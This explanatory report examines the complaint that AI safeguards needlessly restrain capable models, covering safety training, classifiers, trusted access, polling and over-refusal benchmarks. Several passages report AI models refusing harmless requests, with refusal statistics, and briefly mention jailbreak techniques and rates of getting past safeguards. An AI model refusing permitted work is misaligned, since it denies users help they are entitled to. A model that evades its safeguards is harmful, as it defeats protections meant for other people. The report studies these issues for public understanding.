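# The View That AI Safety Measures Needlessly Hold Back Capable Systems

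## What is being called unnecessary restraint?

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini decline certain requests, and OpenAI and Anthropic reserve some abilities for customers they have vetted. Governments have recently added their own limits. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm, whether it is built into the model, placed around it or applied to its release.

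Many users, developers and officials think AI safeguards have gone too far. They see AI as a useful and basically harmless tool that the limits mostly make worse. But a novelist whose chatbot won't discuss a stabbing scene has a different complaint from a company that needs a government's approval for its list of customers, and evidence that addresses one complaint may be irrelevant to the other. Telling these complaints apart requires some knowledge of how chatbots come to have limits.

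### How developers train a chatbot

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains to policymakers that training happens in stages. Developers first gather and clean an enormous quantity of text and images, much of it from the internet. They can remove material they don't want the model to learn at this stage, though filtering on this scale is expensive and makes mistakes. In the next stage, pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples. The model is a network of connections whose strengths are called weights, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model gets an example wrong. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

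The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* demonstrates this by giving two versions of one small model the same message: "I'm feeling overwhelmed with work. What should I do?" The base version continues the text because it hasn't been trained to treat the message as part of a conversation. The other version, which has been through post-training, behaves like an assistant.

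In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers. They also have people rate its answers and reward it for the kind that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In mathematics and programming, they can reward answers that they have verified to be correct. *Safety training* is the part of post-training that teaches a model which requests to decline and how to behave, and it uses much the same methods. A *refusal* is a response in which the model declines all or part of a request. Developers also collect *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent, and train the model to resist them. One old jailbreak was to write the request in Morse code.

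Safety training is part of *alignment*, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, within acceptable limits. Much alignment research concerns things customers never encounter, such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Much of the trouble comes from *dual use*, where the same knowledge or ability serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Good coding skills are valuable to nearly everyone but also help attackers, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges a trade-off between safety and usefulness in such cases. Safety training used to have models guess the user's intent, then answer if it seemed good and refuse if it seemed bad. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to "safe-completions", which focus on the content of the answer. The model helps as far as the company's policy allows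 and leaves out detail that an attacker could act on. OpenAI reported in its safety documentation for *GPT-5* that this made the model both safer and more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse outright.

Some of this restraint is *over-refusal*, the mistaken refusal of a harmless request. In *GPT 5 and 5 instant guardrails, censorships and re-routings*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the remark "it's so hot I would kill for a cold drink" instantly brought a notice that the chatbot could not help with harming people. Developers measure over-refusal, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors while also handling harmful ones more safely, so the trade-off between answering harmless requests and guarding against harmful ones is not fixed.

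### What surrounds the finished model

Developers add further safeguards outside the model. The main one is the *safety classifier*, a separate AI system that inspects requests or answers and flags those that look dangerous. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how OpenAI uses classifiers with its three GPT-5.6 models. A fast classifier scans every conversation for information related to biological, chemical or cyber attacks. On two of the models, a second classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. This second classifier can pause an answer partway through and pass it to a reasoning model, which releases or withholds it.

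Classifiers sometimes produce *false positives*, which are harmless cases that a safeguard flags or blocks, and developers accept some of these on purpose. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign. With this "safety margin", a user who gets past the classifier with a small trick will usually reach only the harmless requests in the margin. But the classifier also stops people with ordinary coding questions.

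When dangerous requests are rare, a safety classifier's mistakes are easier to see than its benefits. Suppose that 100 requests in every million are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 99 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It blocks 99 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones. About 99 per cent of the blocks therefore affect people who meant no harm, and they never see the attacks it stopped. These figures are invented, but where real danger is rare, most blocks will be mistakes unless the share of harmless requests wrongly flagged is even smaller.

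A developer can make safeguards less disruptive to users with a *fallback*, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's strict safeguards caused a dispute. Anthropic used a fallback for this model, so the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests.

Other restrictions depend on a user's conduct or age, so two people can send the same prompt and get different answers. Companies review suspicious accounts and ban some of them. OpenAI trains Astra not to engage in romantic role-play with users it believes are under 18, and to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts flagged as high-risk.

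Developers combine all these measures because each one sometimes fails. Bengio and colleagues reported in late 2025 that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. Models have since become harder to jailbreak, but Anthropic doubts that anyone can make one completely jailbreak-proof.

A company can also limit who may use a model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic let only about 40 organisations use Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for wide release. OpenAI faced similar risks but admitted more users through *trusted access*, a scheme that lifts some safeguards for vetted users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes its version as a framework of identity and trust that helps verified defenders while still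 restricting dangerous requests. Two months later Anthropic released one new model in two forms: Fable 5 for general use, with extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners, without the relevant safeguards.

Governments can also delay or limit a model's release. In *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press on a June 2026 US executive order that set up vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary. That month, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved.

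Most of these outer layers disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it where the developer can't monitor it, and people with the skill can train it to stop refusing requests, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

### Four objects of complaint

People who say AI safety has gone too far may be objecting to limits on what a model will say or do, limits on who may use it, government rules, or alignment research itself. Many of them reject one of these and accept another.

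The writer with the stabbing scene, who posted in the *GPT 5 and 5 instant guardrails, censorships and re-routings* thread, wanted the company to remove the limits on violent content for adults, ask every user's age, and give children the restricted version. Others would reject that arrangement. *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026), a round-up of complaints by The AI Downside, reports that after Anthropic closed Claude to minors in September 2026, several users on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, said they would cancel rather than verify their identity. These customers already used a chatbot that declined requests, but they would not accept an identity check.

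OpenAI objected to government control over access, telling reporters that the process that had narrowed the release of GPT-5.6 should not become the "long-term default". But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published the same day, described the company's own safeguards for the model as its most robust yet.

Critics of safeguards can still support alignment research. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called Fable 5's visible filters on cybersecurity and biology potentially frustrating but within Anthropic's rights. Lambert rejected, on alignment grounds, a hidden safeguard that weakened the model's help with building advanced AI. A model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned", Lambert wrote, in a passage that Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down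 public model we’ve ever seen* quotes.

The opposite combination makes sense too. The *tool view* is the belief that AI systems have no goals of their own and that people can control them like other software. Someone who holds it may think alignment research is a waste of money and still want a filter on bomb recipes, just as people want a guard on a chainsaw without believing that it has motives.

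### Four claims that evidence can test

Whatever its object, the complaint rests on one or more of four claims.

The *harm claim* is that the system is harmless. The strong form holds that the model cannot do serious damage, and the weaker form holds only that it adds nothing to what people can already get elsewhere. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, used the weaker form to argue against the US government's action on Fable 5. In Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), Stamos says he reviewed an analysis of research on the model and found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, did not already pose. Evidence about abilities, misuse and accidents bears directly on both forms. But the weaker form misses a problem that Bengio and colleagues identify in their discussion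 of open-weight models, which is that every release can add an acceptably small risk and these risks accumulate.

The *cost claim* is that safeguards take away more than they are worth. Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude*, a column for Android Authority, complained that Claude increasingly read nefarious purposes into ordinary questions. One columnist's experience over a few weeks is weak evidence, but researchers can count over-refusals and false positives, and can try to measure the *alignment tax*, the loss of ability, speed or money from making a model safer. People who take the dangers seriously also make the cost claim. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, grants that Anthropic has real worries about biological misuse but still calls the range of biology questions that trigger the fallback "sometimes comically" broad.

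The *authority claim* is that someone else has no right to decide. A forum user described being made to feel so immature and stupid that "you cant be trusted with a fork". Someone can give up the harm and cost claims, conceding that a model is risky and that a limit has little downside, and still deny that a private company should set the limit. Facts therefore settle only part of the dispute. An adult has a strong case when the risk falls on that adult alone, but when it falls on strangers, such as the customers of a bank under cyberattack, the user's consent is not enough. The question then becomes which body should decide and who can hold it to account.

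The *motive claim* is that safety is a pretext for profit, politics or power. The same forum user complained of "CYA statements", disclaimers meant to protect the company. The way to test the claim is to look at what the company or government did when safety conflicted with its self-interest. Even a proven bad motive would not settle whether the safeguard is worthwhile. Better brakes make a car safer even if the carmaker fitted them only because it feared lawsuits.

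### The words of the complaint

"Nerfed" comes from video games, where players use it to describe a weapon that the developer has weakened (Nerf is a brand of foam toys). People who call a model "nerfed" are claiming that it has been made less capable and little else, so they may not be referring to a safeguard at all. In late August 2026, Reddit users called some providers' versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek "nerfed", according to The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026), and no safety measure was involved. A few days later, The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) recorded the word being used on Hacker News to describe a release that no longer showed its thinking traces, the text in which a model works through a problem.

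Calling a model "lobotomized" makes the cost claim and also accuses somebody of cutting into a mind. The motive claim often accompanies it. oriongemini's undated essay *AI Lobotomy* pairs the word with "safety-washing" and argues that training on human feedback produces a censor and does little for intelligence. The word fits poorly with the tool view, since a tool has no mind to cut into. It also suggests that safety training spoiled a complete and franker assistant, but the base model was not one, and Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains in ability came increasingly from post-training. Safety training may still make a model less capable, but the fair comparison is with the same model after post-training that left out the refusals. Users can rarely make that comparison. When users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, protested in 2026, one of them used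 the word for a replacement model, as reported in 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’*, but the company had also added advertisements, usage limits and stricter filters.

People who call a system "censored" are making the authority claim, because a censor decides what others may read or say. The word usually also suggests a motive. The writer with the stabbing scene used it more mildly, and was content for children to have the "overly censored version".

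The AI Downside's *‘Responsible AI at Work’* (2026) recounts how Claude refused to help a Hacker News user transcribe a handwritten punk lyric sheet. In early September 2026, the user filed the episode under "Responsible AI at work". The sarcasm makes the claim about motive too, by implying that the responsibility is a pose. The round-up also covers a block on a book of poetry, which looked like a similar refusal until another commenter explained that a copyright filter had caused it. The book had entered the public domain in the United States on 1 January, but nobody had updated the filter. The block was a nuisance, but findings about how dangerous AI is have no bearing on it.

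## How many people think AI safety measures go too far?

Few people want governments to regulate AI less. In American polls from 2026 the share is usually about one in ten or lower, and it is small even among people who use AI heavily. But pollsters have mostly asked about government rules and the pace of development. They have rarely asked whether chatbots refuse too much, for example by declining to write a stabbing scene for a novel, so the polls are a weaker guide to how common that complaint is.

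### What Americans want from government

Sixty-six per cent of Americans want more regulation of AI and 12 per cent want less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 21 October. Navigator is a polling project that advises progressives, but 61 per cent of Republicans wanted more regulation, as did 74 per cent of Democrats. Overall support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025. Frequent users would have the most reason to resent safety rules that mostly got in the way of a useful tool, but 62 per cent of them wanted more regulation, as did 57 per cent of people who love the technology.

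People who think safety measures hold back capable systems presumably also think AI is developing too slowly, but few adults in recent polls say it is. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported a poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. In that poll, 64 per cent thought development was too fast and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults on 17–23 February, the figures were 63 per cent and 2 per cent. In late June, Pew asked 3,488 adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, and 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, while 9 per cent were more excited than concerned (Pew Research Center, 2026).

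The most neutral question about regulation comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which asked whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI. The Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that, of 1,330 adult citizens surveyed between 17 February and 20 March, 65 per cent said too little, 26 per cent about right and 8 per cent too much. Even among the few who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43 per cent said too little, 53 per cent said about right and almost nobody said too much.

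The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked again between 16 June and 19 July and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This time, 68 per cent answered "too little", and the share answering "too much" was still 8 per cent. The dispute over Claude Fable 5's safeguards and the executive order on vetting new models both date from that June, but neither seems to have increased the "too much" share. By October, 76 per cent of 2,980 Americans said the government was doing too little, as did 73 per cent of daily users, according to *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), a University of Southern California survey.

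All these questions let people ask for more regulation without giving anything up, but a few pollsters have asked about trade-offs. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, described a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, conducted on 3–7 April, that made them choose between stricter rules and America's lead over China in AI. A majority chose the rules. Republicans were less keen, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it.

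An earlier Gallup survey asked people to choose between keeping AI rules and developing AI faster. Gallup ran it with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American technological competitiveness. Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind, so some of the 80 per cent may have been thinking mainly of their personal data.

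The minority who think safety measures go too far looks larger when a poll offers an attractive alternative to protection. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters conducted on 15–18 May. Asked what regulation should put first, 80 per cent chose protecting the public interest and 19 per cent chose promoting innovation. Some of that 19 per cent may accept safety rules as long as they leave room for new products.

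### Wanting strict rules while distrusting the companies

One part of the complaint about AI safety is popular, namely that the regulations AI companies propose are meant to benefit the companies. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), by the polling company Verasight, reports a survey of 1,690 adults on 18–19 June about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. Some 43 per cent said that the proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9 per cent said mainly to protect the public. Another 15 per cent saw both motives equally, and a third did not know enough to say.

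This resembles the motive claim, but most people who make it don't ask for fewer limits. In the same poll, 89 per cent wanted the law to require companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 11 per cent were opposed. Even if every opponent was also suspicious of the companies, about three-quarters of the suspicious respondents must have supported the requirement. Eighty per cent would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk.

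These opinions are compatible. A company that designs its own safeguards decides which dangers to address, how thoroughly to test for them and how much to publish. A customer may suspect it of blocking whatever could embarrass it while tolerating risks that would be expensive to remove. That customer could find the refusals irritating and the company's precautions inadequate, and so would have good reason to want an outsider to inspect those precautions.

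Americans tend to trust outside experts more than AI companies to regulate AI. When Navigator Research let people pick the three bodies they most trusted to do so, 48 per cent picked independent experts from outside government and the industry, and 21 per cent picked AI companies. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (April 2026), a survey of 2,840 voters, found that 43 per cent thought the companies should be primarily responsible for the safety of AI, ahead of the government (28 per cent) and an independent body (26 per cent). These results are compatible, because people can hold a company responsible without trusting it. Carmakers, for example, are responsible for their brakes, but somebody else sets the standard.

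Pew Research Center found that 67 per cent of respondents had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, while 59 per cent lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Between 2024 and 2026, distrust of the government on this point rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans. The change of president probably explains these shifts. So a person who tells a pollster they want more regulation may not support the regulation on offer, and might well object to the White House approving a company's list of customers.

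### Who wants fewer rules?

The people who want less regulation are hard to describe because polls contain so few of them. Two polls, the Annenberg survey of June and July and YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026), give enough detail to try. On 17–20 March, YouGov asked 683 adult citizens whether the AI industry should be more or less regulated. Fifty-nine per cent said "much more", the highest share for any industry on a long list that included cryptocurrency, firearms and tobacco. Another 20 per cent said "somewhat more", and about 5 per cent wanted less.

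| Group | Government has done too much, % (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | AI should be less regulated, % (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 5 |
| Democrats | 8 | 3 |
| Independents | 10 | 6 |
| Republicans | 9 | 7 |
| Men | no figure | 4 |
| Women | no figure | 6 |
| Aged 18–29 | 9 | 7 |
| Aged 30–49 (YouGov: 30–44) | 12 | 9 |
| Aged 50–64 (YouGov: 45–64) | 5 | 4 |
| Aged 65 and over | 6 | 3 |
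| Did not use AI in the past month | 13 | no figure |
| Used it a few times or less | 8 | no figure |
| Used it many times or almost daily | 6 | no figure |

Party makes little difference to these figures, but it matters more to whether people are content with things as they are. Annenberg found that 31 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done about the right amount, against 12 per cent of Democrats. Among heavy users the figure was 29 per cent, against 15 per cent of non-users. The typical enthusiast seems to think the present amount of regulation is fine or too small.

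Surprisingly, people who never use AI were twice as likely as heavy users to say that the government had done too much. They may be expressing a general dislike of government, since nearly half of them had heard little or nothing about AI. But only about 30 people in each group gave that answer. The spring wave showed the same pattern, with 14 per cent of non-users and 5 per cent of heavy users, but this is weak confirmation because most of the same people took part in both waves.

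Men view AI more favourably than women do. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, from December 2025, found that 49 per cent of Americans viewed AI favourably, rising to 57 per cent of men and 63 per cent of men under 55. Yet men in YouGov's poll were no more likely than women to want AI less regulated.

The pattern by age is less clear. In both polls the minority was largest among people in their thirties and forties. In the Fox News poll, voters under 30 stood out instead, with 66 per cent ranking public protection above innovation, compared with 88 per cent of those aged 65 and over. But adults under 30 were also the most likely in Annenberg's summer survey to say that the government had done too little (74 per cent), and Pew Research Center found them the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society. Young adults may both worry about AI and value innovation, but the samples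 are too small to tell.

### What people would let a chatbot say

Americans are a little more tolerant, on a few subjects, when the question is what a chatbot may say. YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) asked 1,133 American citizens on 8–10 January what publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do. Eighty-one per cent would forbid instructions for making weapons, and 87 per cent would forbid instructions for making illegal drugs. Fifty-four per cent would forbid even medical information that stops short of a diagnosis or treatment plan, while 27 per cent would allow it. On personal legal advice, 49 per cent were against and 27 per cent in favour. Of the 15 uses, only advice on investments and finance had more supporters than opponents, by 40 per cent to 35.

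The public is stricter than the companies on medical and legal questions, which chatbots answer every day. Men were more permissive than women on these subjects. Thirty-five per cent of men would allow legal advice, against 18 per cent of women, and 32 per cent would allow medical information, against 21 per cent of women. People with family incomes of $100,000 or more were also more permissive, splitting evenly on legal advice and favouring financial advice by 59 per cent to 25. Any public constituency for less cautious chatbots is probably among better-off people and men who want professional advice without paying a professional.

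The same survey included a question about social media that is similar to one about over-refusal. Only 7 per cent thought that the major platforms regulated posts too strictly, and 56 per cent thought they weren't strict enough.

British opinion is at least as restrictive. In January 2026 more than nine in ten people told YouGov that they agreed with existing safeguards meant to stop AI from giving instructions for weapons, drugs or self-harm, producing hate speech, or making sexual images of children or of adults who had not consented. YouGov asked during a row over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which users were prompting to "undress" women and children in photographs. The row may have raised the figures slightly.

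Britons also support AI regulation in general. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reported that 72 per cent of 3,513 UK residents would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62 per cent in 2023. In later polling by the institute, covered in CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*, 89 per cent backed an independent regulator with enforcement powers.

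The widest comparison is a 33-country survey that YouGov and its partners carried out in October 2024 for the think tank The Future of Free Speech (2025). The think tank's executive director discussed the results in *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, published by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group. In every country, fewer than half supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Approval of political deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of politicians, never exceeded 38 per cent.

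This dismayed the director. Most democracies protect such speech when a person produces it, and the essay argues that they should not be "mere megaphones for majorities". That is a form of the authority claim, and polling can't refute it. If adults have a right to read blasphemous jokes, they have it even if most of their neighbours would rather they didn't. But given the polls, anyone who makes this argument can't claim to speak for the public.

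### How much weight the polls can bear

The size of the minority depends heavily on the alternative a pollster offers, as AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows within a single survey. The institute, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10–11 June. Asked to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, respondents chose the standards by 78 per cent to 8. The standards option mentioned preventing AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control, while the other option left all responsibility for illegal acts with users. When the choice was between government-led and company-led standards, 24 per cent chose company-led standards. Support for oversight was lowest, at 59 per cent, when the institute asked only whether people supported national-security testing of the most capable models.

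The context of a poll can affect the answers even when the question hardly changes. When YouGov listed AI among other industries, 59 per cent of people said it should be "much more regulated". A few weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked nearly the same question in a poll about AI, and 48 per cent gave that answer. The total wanting more regulation was similar in both polls, at 79 and 75 per cent, so people seem surer that they want more regulation than how much more they want.

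Polls tend to produce answers their sponsors can use. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), from a think tank that promotes innovation, found that 56 per cent of Britons wanted policymakers to move cautiously before making new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. This was easy to agree with, because few people want unintended consequences. The same poll found a much closer split on the pace of AI, with 43 per cent wanting it to advance responsibly at the expense of speed and 39 per cent wanting it to advance fast enough to stay at the frontier. In FIRE's *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), a January poll of 1,000 Americans, 72 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about everyday AI, and the same share were concerned about the government regulating what people express with its help.

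On the other side of the debate, Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) states that most Australians think the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, but its own figure is 46 per cent, short of a majority.

Sponsorship can't explain the main result, though. Pew, AP-NORC and Annenberg recruit their panels by random sampling and aren't promoting an AI bill. In their polls, 2 to 8 per cent of respondents think AI is moving too slowly or regulation has gone too far, which is no higher than the advocacy group's lowest figure.

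A better reason for caution is that most people haven't thought much about AI policy. When Blue Rose Research (2026) compared 39 political issues in January, AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress grew from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 21 per cent in October 2026, while 61 per cent chose inflation and the cost of living. In Verasight's June poll, 56 per cent felt too unfamiliar with the situation to say whether they trusted Anthropic or the government more to judge a model's safety. Opinions this weak might change once rules began to have visible drawbacks.

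Many people evidently want both powerful AI systems and strict safety rules, and would be unhappy with a safeguard that needlessly made a system worse. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to call promoting innovation a very important aim for government policy. They were also about equally likely to say this of human control of AI. Vigers and Lall reported that 79 per cent of Americans thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than others. A poll that makes people choose between more capable AI and stricter rules shows which they would give up first, but not how much of it they would give up.

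People who approve of a restriction may still object when an AI refuses their own request. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 American citizens on 1–5 April, 54 per cent said that AI tools should not be allowed to provide medical information. Thirty per cent had already asked an AI for health advice, and another 22 per cent would consider it. The supporters of a ban and the people open to asking may be largely different groups, since 42 per cent would not even consider asking. In that case, much of the support for a ban comes from people who would not ask anyway, and it outweighs opposition from those who would. Experiments that show people actual refusals are a better guide to how they would react.

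General polls also include few of the people who complain most. Only 11 per cent of YouGov's respondents had ever used AI to help with coding, and security researchers and biologists are far rarer. A sample of a thousand adults might include a handful of them or none, so the national figures would look the same even if nearly all of them thought safety classifiers obstructed their work.

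## What do safeguards cost the people who use a model?

Biologists and security researchers are too few to shift an opinion poll, but tests can directly measure how often a model refuses their requests. Safeguards can block harmless requests, and they can make the model worse at the requests it does answer. Current models refuse very few everyday questions that only sound dangerous, but some refuse a large share of legitimate biology requests. The evidence that safety training makes today's leading models less capable is much weaker, because the clearest recent losses come from experiments on smaller open-weight models.

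### Why safeguards block harmless requests

Safety training works through examples and rewards, so a model learns to refuse requests that resemble the dangerous ones in its training, which can include harmless requests. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found in *XSTest* that Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, mistook the question "Where can I buy a can of coke?" for a request for illegal drugs. They concluded that models were reacting too strongly to particular words.

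A safety classifier scores each request or answer for how dangerous it looks and blocks everything above a threshold that the developer sets. Some harmless requests score higher than some dangerous ones, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Lowering the threshold stops more attackers but also more innocent users. The developer therefore partly decides how many innocent users are blocked. For an early version described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic chose thresholds that caught as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping added false positives to at most 0.5 per cent of the longer conversations in a public collection of real chats. For single questions, it allowed up to 5 per cent. When a classifier checks an answer as the model writes it, one false positive cuts off the rest of the answer.

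These mistakes are most common in dual-use subjects, where a vaccine researcher and a poisoner can ask the same question, and even a perfect reading of the words may not show what each will do with the answer. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 model twice for the same details of how to ignite a fireworks material from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when it began "Tell me how to light". It would therefore have helped a criminal who used technical language and refused a hobbyist who asked more bluntly.

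### When a block is worthwhile

The invented figures from the first section can show when such mistakes are acceptable. Out of a million sessions, 100 are dangerous. A company's classifier flags 99 of those, but it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, or 9,999 sessions. Only about 1 per cent of its flags are correct.

That sounds like a useless classifier, but whether to block also depends on how bad the danger is. Say that an answer brings a benefit *B* when the session is harmless and does harm *H* when it is dangerous, and that a flagged session has probability *p* of being dangerous. Answering it is then worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH* on average, and blocking it is worth nothing. The company should block when *pH* is larger than (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to:

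*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If *H* is 10,000 times *B*, the company should block any session with more than a 1 in 10,001 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.01 per cent. A flagged session has a 0.98 per cent chance, almost a hundred times that threshold, so the flags are justified even though 99 in every 100 fall on harmless sessions. If *H* is only 50 times *B*, the threshold rises to 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent, and the flags do more harm than good. The break-even point is an *H* of 101*B*, because the classifier blocks 101 harmless sessions for every dangerous one.

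The totals for all million sessions show how much is at stake in each case.

| Policy | Net benefit if *H* = 50*B* | Net benefit if *H* = 10,000*B* |
|---|---|---|
| Answer every session | 994,900*B* | −100*B* |
| Block the flagged sessions | 989,851*B* | 979,901*B* |

With the milder danger, the classifier wastes about half a per cent of the model's value. With the more serious one, a model without a classifier does slightly more harm than good, and a responsible company would not release it. In that case, the classifier lets people use the model in 989,901 harmless sessions, although nearly everyone it blocks has a legitimate complaint.

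Several things can move the break-even point. The harm claim matters here because *H* is only the harm that the answer adds, which shrinks if an attacker could easily find the same information elsewhere. Attackers can also rephrase and try again. If the classifier ends up stopping only half of them, *H* has to exceed about 200*B* for blocking to be worthwhile. Falling back to a weaker model lowers the threshold. If that model can supply four-fifths of the benefit without giving dangerous help, each false positive loses only a fifth of the benefit, and blocking is worthwhile once *H* exceeds about 20*B*.

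The classifier's accuracy matters most. One that still caught 99 dangerous sessions but wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of harmless ones would block 500 harmless sessions, and would be worth using if *H* were just over 5*B*. Nobody knows *H* precisely, and the estimates of people who disagree about AI safety differ by enormous factors, but those differences matter less when the classifier is more accurate.

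### How often models refuse harmless requests

Röttger and colleagues tested for over-refusal with 250 safe questions that contain alarming words, and added 200 dangerous ones for contrast. With Meta's standing instructions, Llama 2 fully refused 38 per cent of the safe questions and partly refused another 22 per cent. Without them, it fully refused 14 per cent. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4 per cent, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. A Mistral model with no safety instructions refused almost nothing, but it also complied with even the most dangerous requests, so a low refusal rate alone does not show that a model can tell safe requests from dangerous ones.

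The following year, *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) produced 80,000 test prompts by having one model write harmful requests and turn them into harmless ones. Three other models then voted on whether each prompt was safe. Across 32 chatbots, those that refused the most harmful requests also tended to refuse the most harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean an identical order). This is good evidence that developers at the time were making models safer in ways that also made them refuse more harmless requests. It doesn't show that this trade-off was unavoidable, and Cui and colleagues found that newer models usually refused fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors.

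Newer models do better on both tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports results from August 2026 for six recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models themselves refused between 0.4 and 2.8 per cent of the safe XSTest questions. Refusal rates varied much more on the hardest part of OR-Bench, about 1,300 prompts that several large models had refused in 2024. Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2 per cent of these, GPT-5.6 Sol 9.9 per cent and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 32.8 per cent.

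But a separate classifier blocked another 17.4 per cent of these prompts before Opus 5 could finish an answer. Nearly three-quarters of the blocks an Opus 5 user would have met came from the classifier, so further safety training of the model could not have removed them. The hardest prompts probably also include more mislabelled ones than the full set, because several models would refuse a prompt that is actually dangerous. These percentages are useful for comparing models, but they are a poor measure of how often an ordinary user meets a refusal.

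Jordan also repeated each refused prompt four times. Roughly 2 to 15 per cent of those that were harmless or merely controversial, depending on the model, got both answers and refusals. The share also depended heavily on how Jordan treated borderline replies. Two people can therefore give the same model the same prompt and disagree in good faith about whether it refuses.

Tests on ordinary text give a better idea of everyday use. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social and political topics. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 per cent, and GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. Because they repeated the test regularly, Dai and colleagues also found unannounced changes. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 became much more likely to refuse text about Israel, and in early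 September GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion. Such unpredictability is a problem in itself for a business that has built a product on the model.

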